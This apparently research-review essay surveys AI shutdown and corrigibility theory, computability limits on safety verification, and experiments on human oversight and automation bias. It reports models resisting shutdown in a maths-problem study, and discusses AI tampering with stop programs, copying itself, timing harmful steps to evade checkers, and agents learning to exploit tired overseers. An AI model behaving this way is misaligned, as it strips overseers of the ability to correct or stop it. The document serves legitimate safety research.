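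One response is to accept the last row of the table. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. If the AI became capable enough to overcome its restrictions, it would use that ability to shut itself down. Conitzer recognises the danger that the AI might first create other powerful systems to make sure it stayed off.

Thornley proposes removing the agent's preference between shorter and longer runs, so that it compares only courses of events that last equally long. Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents this way to collect coins in small grid worlds. Thorstad reports that the agents learned to choose randomly between shorter and longer runs while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had.

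Thorstad objects that this makes agents much less useful. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100. An ordinary agent chooses the long run, but an agent that picks either with equal probability collects 50.5 coins on average, and the loss grows with the value of the long run. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also objects that the agent decides as if a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command were certain. An agent that doesn't prefer to run longer might therefore still plan as though the shutdown would fail.

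### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi's solution is to reward obedience directly. It begins with a negative theorem, which shows that no ordinary reward can make an agent satisfy all five conditions in every environment. The environments in the proof include a way for the agent to raise its own reward permanently, and disasters that the reward mistakenly counts as good. Nayebi therefore gives the agent five objectives, in order of priority:

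1. wait for human approval
2. keep the off switch working
3. say only true things
4. avoid irreversible changes
5. do the task

Each objective has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the objectives above it. Suppose there are only two objectives, the first and the last. The last is the task, which is worth between −20 and +20 and has a weight of 1. On the first objective, which has a weight of 21, waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1. An agent that waits then scores at least 21 − 20 = 1 in total, and one that acts without approval scores at most −21 + 20 = −1, so the agent waits however valuable the action seems.

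Nayebi proves that, in a single round of an off-switch game, the best policy for an agent with all five objectives is to wait, leave the switch working and tell the truth. This holds even if the human and the agent have different information, and however reliable the human is. With the human who errs 30 per cent of the time, the robot in the original game acts at once, for an expected value of 7. Nayebi's agent waits and defers to the human, which lowers the expected value to 5.7.

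This is much closer to what people usually mean by control. The result is less surprising than it may sound, because the designer has written obedience into the reward and given it the largest weight. The five objectives still add up to a single number. The proof assumes that the agent really has these objectives, and building such an agent is the hard part.

An obedient agent can also do harm. If an action has an expected value of −8 and the human approves everything, an agent that waits for approval will still take the action. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human implies the other. To guarantee benefit as well, Nayebi borrows two assumptions from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), vigilance and caution. Vigilance means that the human always switches the agent off when, given what they know, shutdown has a higher expected value than the proposed action.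 A vigilant human may lack information but never overlooks or misjudges the information they have. The finance officer who approved a duplicate invoice after two seconds was probably not vigilant in this sense. Caution means that shutting down at the start does no harm on average.

Real training would reproduce the five objectives only approximately. Suppose the learned reward differs from the intended one by at most ε₁ in any situation, and the agent's plans fall short of the best possible by at most ε₂. Nayebi proves that the probability of failure in one round is at most C × (ε₂ + 4ε₁), where C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. If C is 1.5 and both errors are 0.01, this probability is at most 7.5 per cent.

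The theorem for many rounds covers only agents whose discount factor γ is below 1/9, where γ is how much a reward in the next round counts compared with the same reward now. This limit follows from the theorem's requirement that each safety margin be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest weighted value of the task. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times the fourth weight because the first three weights are each larger than the fourth. An agent that plans ahead usually needs a γ close to 1.

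The long-run guarantee of benefit has a similar problem. It gives assurance only if the task's expected value in the worst round is at least as high as the maximum possible in a round, which is true of hardly any real task. The single-round theorem is still a clear account of what obedience requires, but Nayebi has not yet extended it to agents that carry out long projects.

### From idealised agents to trained models

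All of these theorems apply to idealised agents, which have exact values and probabilities and choose accordingly. Developers don't write a value function into a large language model, and nobody has shown that training gives it one that meets the theorems' conditions. This limits how far the reassuring theorems apply to such models, and Thorstad argues that it limits the worrying ones too.

Thorstad's main objection to using Thornley's theorem as evidence of danger is that the agent in it has not been asked to shut down. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something it shouldn't but drops it when told to. A request changes what the agent has reason to believe. In the off-switch example, suppose the human errs 5 per cent of the time and has just asked the robot to stop. The probability that the action is bad rises from 0.1 to 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045), or about 0.68. The expected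 value of going ahead falls from 7 to about −10.4, so the robot now prefers to shut down. An agent that values respecting human wishes would also care whether it had interfered with the button, which violates one of Thornley's assumptions.

The reply works for agents that care about what people want. Thorstad says that anyone who expects catastrophic resistance has to defend the assumption that future agents won't care enough. That is a reasonable criticism of the theorem, but the case for a stop button doesn't depend on the assumption being likely. Operators most need the button if training has gone wrong, and an agent that has learned the wrong values may have no reason to act on the information in their request.

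Thorstad also examines an argument by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. In a new situation, shutdown is only one of many options, so they conclude that most of these functions favour something else. Thorstad replies that trained models generalise, and that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This seems right about current models, but it doesn't show how they generalise about shutdown.

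Tests on trained models provide more direct evidence. In a study that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A stronger instruction, which gave shutdown priority over everything else, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also telling them how to comply.

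Much of this resistance therefore seems to have come from conflicting instructions. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which tests a small model, similarly warns that a model that chooses to keep running doesn't necessarily have a goal of self-preservation. The maths study tested models from 2025, and its results may not hold for their successors. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn any recorded agent run into a shutdown test, which should make it easier to test new models and more varied tasks.

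Good test results are not enough to show that the theorems apply to a trained model. Nayebi's bound holds only if the reward error is limited in every possible situation, while tests measure the error in a sample of situations. To apply the off-switch game, researchers would have to show that the model treats a correction as evidence about what people value, and that it still does so when it is confident and the person is often wrong. Until researchers can show that these conditions hold, the theorems are more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting what a model will do.

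### No general procedure for finding unsafe programs

No checker can read every agent's program and determine whether the agent will ever do something forbidden, so such a checker is not an available alternative to designing agents that accept shutdown. This limit comes from computability theory. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts.

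Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use the undecidability of the halting problem to prove that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. For any program T and input I, one can build a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful step if and only if T halts on I. A perfect detector of harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works if the harmful step is an unapproved payment.

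Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Suppose that a program which runs forever and does nothing lacks the property, and that some program Q has it. Then a program that silently runs T on I and then behaves like Q has the property exactly if T halts on I, so a procedure that decided the property would also decide whether T halts. If the program that does nothing has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property. The theorem covers only behaviour, so a checker can still decide whether a program's text is less than a hundred lines long.

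Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to AI models. They assume that a judge already exists, meaning a program that determines whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. A checker would have to determine whether a model's outputs always satisfy the judge. For any proposed checker, they describe a model that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the model's own code. If the checker classifies the model as aligned, the model produces an unacceptable output, and if the checker classifies it as misaligned, the model produces only acceptable ones. The checker therefore either gives a wrong answer or never finishes.

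These theorems rule out a checker that always gives an answer and is always right, but not one that sometimes refuses a safe program. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a program when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it otherwise, so a system that also blocks harmless programs doesn't count. Such a system might still contain an AI in the ordinary sense of the word, so the title of their paper overstates their result.

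Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, conclude more broadly that theorems of this kind rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. The theorems do rule out a method that gives such guarantees for every program, but a proof about one particular program can be as certain as any other proof. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. This doesn't follow, because a programming language that can express every computation can also express a program that prints "hello" and stops, which is predictable even though no method predicts every program in the language.

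### Evidence of violations and evidence of safety

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) explains in more detail what checkers can and can't establish. A gatekeeper reads a program written by an AI assistant and looks for a certificate, which is evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three kinds of rule.

| Rule | Can a method eventually confirm every violation? | Can a method eventually confirm every compliant program? |
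|---|---|---|
| never perform a forbidden action | yes | no |
| never let published output depend on a secret | no | no |
| answer every request eventually | no | no |

The gatekeeper can confirm a breach of the first rule by running the program until it performs the forbidden action, but no amount of running can establish that it never will. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks each even number above 2 in turn and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. Breaches of the second rule can be impossible to confirm because a missing output may only be late. For the third rule, running the program can confirm neither a breach nor compliance, because a customer who is still waiting may still get an answer, and a program that has answered a thousand requests may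 ignore the next.

For the first rule, every correct certification method fails to certify some safe program about as long as the method's own code. Pérez-Acle constructs such a program, which searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A correct method can never issue that certificate, because the program would then open the safe and be unsafe. The search therefore never succeeds, the safe stays shut, and the program is safe but uncertified.

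Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require something that a program visibly does. "Obtain approval before the first payment" is such a rule, because once the program has done it, nothing later can change that. "Obtain approval before every payment" is harder, because the program must never make an unapproved payment. Deployers usually need the second rule, so they have to restrict the programs they accept or block unapproved payments as they happen.

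### An incompleteness theorem that proves less than it seems to

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) looks for a limit on checking even single decisions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, but a million random digits generally need a program about as long as the digits themselves. Hasan lets x be a record of one interaction, containing an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy.

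The theorem concerns any fixed system of proof that proves only true statements. It shows that once n is large enough, the system can't prove any statement of this form:

`P(x) and K(x) > n`

Suppose the system could prove, for n = 1,000,000, that some specific string x cannot be described in n bits or fewer. A program could then search through all possible proofs, stop at the first that proves such a statement, and print x. This program might take 10,000 bits, plus about 20 bits to store n. It would therefore describe x in about 10,020 bits, which contradicts the proof that any description of x needs more than a million.

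The theorem shows only that the system can't prove compliance and high complexity together. Gregory Chaitin had already proved in 1974 that such systems can't prove the complexity claim on its own for large n. This doesn't establish Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity, because a verifier doesn't need to prove that the behaviour is complex. Suppose the policy is that a car must keep at least 30 metres from any obstacle, and x contains a million random-looking sensor readings. A computer can prove compliance by comparing each reading with 30, however complex the readings are.

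If a program can check compliance with a policy from a finite record, a reasonably strong proof system can prove every true case of compliance by carrying out the check. Hasan sensibly recommends that each AI output come with its own proof of compliance, but this assumes that the proof exists. The theorem gives no reason to doubt that it does for policies such as minimum distances or spending limits.

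### Building only programs that can be checked

The usual reply to undecidability is that engineers don't have to run arbitrary programs. They can choose ones designed for verification and reject the rest, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose in their plan for guaranteed safe AI. Melo and colleagues themselves argue that engineers can build infinitely many systems that are aligned by construction, starting from components and operations with proven properties.

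Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected this reply for superintelligence. They argue that formal verification works for restricted programs such as train schedulers, but that an AI helping with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a fully general programming language and the state of the world as its input. This is a serious objection to proofs about the whole AI, but a weaker one to proofs about a separate component that limits what the AI can do.

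One restriction is to require every program to halt. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If the input is always L bits long, one could in principle check all 2^L inputs. But an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, has around 10³⁰¹ possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as it appears and replacing any unacceptable output with a harmless default. This works for any model that halts, however complicated, as long as someone can write the judge.

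An AI agent calls its model repeatedly, and the loop may never end even if each call does. An output filter would then have no final result to check. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit on the number of steps, after which the system must enter a final state and stay there. Whether the system is aligned then becomes decidable in principle, but the answer may still take far too long to compute.

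Pérez-Acle shows how long checking a program can take. If the program has a time limit, a checker can run it in a sandbox until the limit. No checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. For a program limited to an hour, an hour's test may be acceptable, at least if the test reproduces the inputs that the program will meet. If the only limit is memory, m bits allow 2^m states, and the worst case is infeasible for any computer of ordinary size.

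Nayebi makes a similar proposal for corrigibility. No procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the corrigibility conditions. But Nayebi argues that a randomised procedure can efficiently check for violations over a limited number of steps. If the procedure works by sampling runs, it can easily miss rare failures. A violation that occurs in one run in a million has a 99 per cent chance of not appearing in 10,000 runs.

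*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues directly against Melo and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although this may be intractable. But he or she notes that no procedure can decide whether a safety property holds across all possible finite systems. This matters for an AI that rewrites itself, because each new version may be a different system. A further theorem shows that no procedure can decide in general whether the next rewrite will preserve safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that certification can last only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

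That conclusion is too strong. The theorem assumes that self-modification turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. Engineers could instead build a process that installs a new version only if it comes with a checkable proof that it keeps the safety property. The system's behaviour could then keep changing, and every version would have the property. The process would have to reject some harmless improvements for lack of a proof, perhaps including the most valuable ones.

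The practical burden of a restriction depends on how many useful programs it excludes. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, rejects any program that it can't prove safe, including some that are safe. Pérez-Acle tried cautious methods on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. They classified 98.2 per cent of the programs as safe or unsafe, with no errors. A cruder method, which accepted only models with no forbidden action anywhere, admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe three-state models but only 47.3 per cent of the safe five-state ones.

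The difficult cases also seem rare unless someone looks for them. Among 2.2 million longer random programs, 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. But programs written by a capable AI are not random. An AI trying to get a harmful program past a checker could delay the harmful step until after the test, so a low failure rate on random programs is weak evidence about such an AI.

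Containment verification avoids the problem because the proof doesn't require predicting what the model will propose. Engineers can likewise prove that a separate stop program ends the agent's process when the operator presses stop, without knowing whether the agent would have resisted. That proof doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the program, copying itself to another computer first or persuading the operator not to press the button, so engineers need separate evidence that it can't. Computability theory doesn't show that any of these actions is impossible to prevent.

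## Experiments on how well people supervise machines

Proofs about stop buttons and approval steps assume that a person will notice trouble and act in time. Automation may make people less able to do this. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People who only watch get worse at both tasks, and the more reliable the machine is, the less practice its operator has had when it fails.

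Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial process plants. An operator who no longer controls a plant by hand loses the fine timing the work requires, but still has to take over when something is wrong and the work is harder than usual. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and there is rarely that much time in an emergency. Bainbridge also cites Mackworth's 1950 research on vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

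*Ironies of Automation* reports no new experiment, so its claims are best read as hypotheses. Researchers have since tested some of them on drivers, doctors and, more recently, people who supervise AI agents.

### Taking back the wheel

In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the driver may watch a film, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent. The time budget is the time from the request to the point where the automation can no longer handle the situation.

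The review cites an analysis of 520 cases, in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. The experiments in the review tested time budgets from 2 to 60 seconds. A budget of 7 seconds is common, and researchers' recommendations range from 5 to 15.

Liang and colleagues list 23 factors that affect takeover time, including fatigue, drowsiness and whatever else the driver is doing. Mentally demanding tasks tend to slow drivers down most. Four of the experiments give an idea of the sizes involved:

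| What changed | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| light traffic → heavy traffic | 2.58 s → 3.52 s |
| younger drivers → older drivers, both reading | 3.61 s → 4.33 s |
| visual warning with vibration → visual warning only | 1.88 s → 2.42 s |
| time budget of 3 s → time budget of 11 s | 2.07 s → 3.47 s |

The effect of age is uncertain, because another experiment found no significant difference. The last row shows that drivers use extra time, and they usually take over more smoothly as a result. But beyond some point, more warning stops helping, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

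A driver who makes the first input after the average 2.72 seconds still has to brake or steer around the obstacle within the 7-second budget. One study found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds after the first input to keep collisions below a set rate. The drivers in heavy traffic would have 7 − 3.52 = 3.48 seconds left on average. Many would have less, because takeover times are skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the mean.

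Much of this research uses driving simulators. Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. In 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers, the average time was only 1.14 seconds. The drivers may also have differed. If the manufacturers used test drivers who were already watching the road, their times are poor evidence of how quickly someone who is reading would take over. Another study in the review concluded that 7 seconds may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers.

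### Advice that is usually right

A takeover request at least alerts the driver to a problem. When a machine makes a mistake without warning, its supervisor has to notice the mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, makes supervisors less likely to do so.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence from medicine. In the clearest experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

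| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. Part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's health was at stake. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not how often this happens at work.

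Training doesn't remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately added errors to three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, and the difference was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained doctors, so the course may still have helped.

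The problem may not be specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert. People may find it hard to reject advice that takes a lot of work to check.

Some studies find smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in radiography, participants' accuracy fell by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong (9.6 points among students) and rose by 13.4 when it was right. An AI that is right 95 per cent of the time would therefore raise overall accuracy by 0.95 × 13.4 − 0.05 × 4.8, or about 12.5 points, so a person can become much more accurate overall while getting worse at catching the machine's mistakes.

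The best evidence of the benefit comes from a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with 105,934 women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings was no worse. This is much stronger evidence than any of the experiments on automation bias, but it concerns the joint performance of people and software, so it doesn't show how often the readers caught the software's errors.

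A much smaller study measured that directly. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. They may have taken the absence of a prompt to mean there was no cancer. Of the medical experiments, this is the closest to a test of vigilance, but it tests how people respond to a machine's omissions, not how attention fades over a long shift.

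### Skills without practice

Bainbridge's claim about fading skills is harder to test, because researchers have to take the machine away. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss among doctors. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies without the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

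The 95 per cent confidence interval for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the fall, and three months is too short to show whether a loss would last. In a separate randomised trial, similar software raised adenoma detection from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent while it was switched on. A hospital could therefore find more adenomas overall while its doctors become less able to find them when the software fails.

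### Supervising AI agents

Research on agents is newer, and most studies last hours rather than months. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents that carried out tasks on live websites. They compared four strategies, which differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they engaged with it. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people's success at stopping such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. Although people had a stop button, whether they intervened also depended on whether they recognised that a risky moment called for judgement.

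People may also check an agent's work diligently and still miss the fault. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) oversaw agents that wrote code, some of which contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected the output but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. How often they found defects varied a lot between tasks, but their confidence hardly varied. A deployer would therefore learn little about what reviewers miss by counting their checks or asking how sure they are.

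Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers. Besides approving and checking the agent's work, the developers set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that planning reduced exposure to problems more reliably than it improved the response to them.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that current ways of building and deploying agents contribute to this. One mechanism is approval fatigue, in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. The finance officer who approves a duplicate invoice after two seconds could be an example.

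The evidence they gather is more mixed than their position suggests. Developers describe the work as mind-numbing and feel distant from the code they review. Some treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other studies link AI use to weaker critical thinking, and early evidence shows reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. These findings make it plausible that people overseeing agents get tired and take shortcuts. They are weaker evidence of permanent skill loss, because many come from other tasks or from self-reports.

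Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired overseers approve plans that sound fluent, developers treat those approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, and the agent gets better at obtaining approval. This is a hypothesis, but a worrying one, because training would teach the agent to exploit its overseers' fatigue.

People may adapt to supervising agents, as they learned to judge the results of search engines, but there are good reasons to expect this to take longer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine only returns results, whereas an agent acts on a plan that its user has to follow as it unfolds. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. To find out whether people adapt, studies would need to follow the same overseers for months and regularly test them without the agent.

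### Designs that help

Some design changes make people better supervisors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

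This is a useful gain, but the doctors relied partly on a second machine to decide when to distrust the first. If all three rating models make the same mistake as the model they rate, the light will be green when it should be red, and the doctors may then check even less. The trial also doesn't show how much each part of the design contributed to the gain.

In one driving experiment, adding vibration to a visual warning shortened drivers' takeover time by 0.54 seconds, during which a car at 120 kilometres per hour travels 18 metres. Liang and colleagues propose having the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. The prediction could use sensors on the wheel and pedals and a camera that follows the driver's gaze. Nobody has yet established how large the buffer should be for different drivers and situations.

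The usual suggestion for approval steps is to make people stop and think. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) cites research showing that an interruption helps only if it gets people to engage rather than click out of habit. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own decision before they see the agent's, which at least requires them to make one. They also recommend grouping related actions for review, rotating staff, and making sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving. These proposals draw on earlier research, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them together.

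Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. Where a failure develops within seconds, she thought the response should be automatic, and that nobody should build the plant if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

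In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) place such measures in a broader framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding way to do this is handover, where a person takes over when the machine reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder, because the person must also recognise when the machine is wrong. The most demanding is synergy, where people correct the machine's errors and leave its good decisions unchanged, ideally so that the two together do better than either would alone.

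The framework also spreads oversight over several people. A radiologist may correct one report, while a developer looks for trends across thousands and a compliance officer enforces the rules. A sepsis warning system shows why this is needed. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Even a vigilant doctor can't detect that pattern from one alert at a time, so having someone check the overall results would have helped more than any change to the doctor's screen.

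Gaube and colleagues offer a definition and a template rather than experimental results, so their framework doesn't show which arrangement works best. It does make clear that experiments should measure harm prevented, which few of the studies on agents have done.

### A quiet shift is hard to reproduce

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job. Its example of an overseer who lacks self-control is someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. Researchers have trouble recreating this monotony in the laboratory because they need something to happen while the participant is there. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half of the recommendations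 were wrong, whereas an overseer at work may see one serious error in months.

Suppose a drone needs its operator to intervene once in 1,000 hours. To observe 30 such events, researchers would have to watch for 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. They therefore make events more frequent, which may make participants more watchful. Knowing that someone is observing them may have the same effect. But nothing bad happens if participants fail, so they may try less hard. These effects work in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown.

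Experiments are more reliable for comparisons. If one warning produces faster responses than another in the same simulator, it may well do so on the road too, even if the response times differ there. Experiments can also reveal a kind of failure that designers hadn't considered, such as overlooking a cancer because the software marked nothing.

Deployers can test reviewers in conditions closer to real ones by planting errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, in their everyday work. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 67 to 89 per cent. But frequent planted errors change the task too. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate. Mitchell and colleagues add that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an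 employer could use the results to judge reviewers' performance.

### Numbers for an operator model

Some of these measurements could replace the assumed probabilities in models of human operators. Takeover times are the most obvious candidate, as long as modellers use the whole distribution. The older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, about 8 per cent would take longer than 7 seconds. A model that used only the average would have every driver respond within that time. The takeovers in that experiment weren't urgent, however, and drivers with a 7-second limit might hurry, so the model should use data collected under the same time limit.

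A model also needs the probability that the operator misses an error of the machine, and here the choice of figure matters a great deal. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of 10,000 hazards, and an operator watches the same scene. If the operator behaves like the breast-screening readers, there are two possible estimates:

| Figure used for the operator | Share of the 500 missed hazards that the operator also misses | Hazards that both miss |
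|---|---|---|
| detection rate measured without the machine | 29% | 145 |
| detection rate measured with the machine | 61% | 305 |

Only the second figure describes someone supervising the machine. A checker that used the first would compute the wrong risk even if its mathematics were correct. The figures come from ten readers, so they illustrate the problem but are not values a checker should use.

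The model should also include false alarms from the operator, as in the off-switch game. An experiment that reports only one accuracy score, averaged over right and wrong advice, doesn't give separate rates for false alarms and missed errors.

Fatigue and loss of skill would need measurements from the same people over time, which are scarce. Understanding is even harder to measure. Feng points out that looking at the road, understanding the scene and being able to control the car develop at different speeds, so the first touch of the wheel doesn't fully show that a driver is ready. A model that treats that touch as the return of control could certify a handover to someone who hasn't yet seen the obstacle. Feng recommends testing drivers' comprehension separately and comparing it with how they then drive. With such data, a model could include a state in which the driver is holding the wheel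 but doesn't yet understand the scene, and a checker could compute how often the car would reach the roadworks in that state.

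## Records from deployed systems and the commercial case for less supervision

In an experiment, the researcher makes sure that somebody is supervising. Once a system is in service, the deployer decides whether anyone supervises it, how many machines each person looks after and what that person may do. The deployer also pays the supervisors' wages, which are a running cost, while another copy of the software costs very little. A system that waits for permission gets less done. A competitor that avoids both the wages and the delays can charge less or deliver sooner, so even a deployer that values human control has a reason to cut it.

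### What supervision costs

Suppose a company flies delivery drones beyond their operators' sight. Each drone needs help about once an hour, at random times. An operator takes two minutes on average to deal with a request and costs $30 an hour. The simplest standard model of a queue then gives these figures:

| Drones per operator | Operator cost per drone-hour | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
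| 5 | $6.00 | 0.4 minutes |
| 10 | $3.00 | 1 minute |
| 20 | $1.50 | 4 minutes |
| 25 | $1.20 | 10 minutes |
| 30 | $1.00 | grows without limit |

The early cuts save a lot of money and hardly lengthen the wait. Going from 20 drones to 25 saves only 30 cents per drone-hour, but raises the average wait from 4 minutes to 10. With 30 drones, requests take up all of the operator's time, and the backlog keeps growing. A careful deployer would stop well before that point if it bore the cost of drones waiting for help. Whether it does depends partly on liability law. The deployer also sees the savings every month, while the longer wait may do no visible harm for years.

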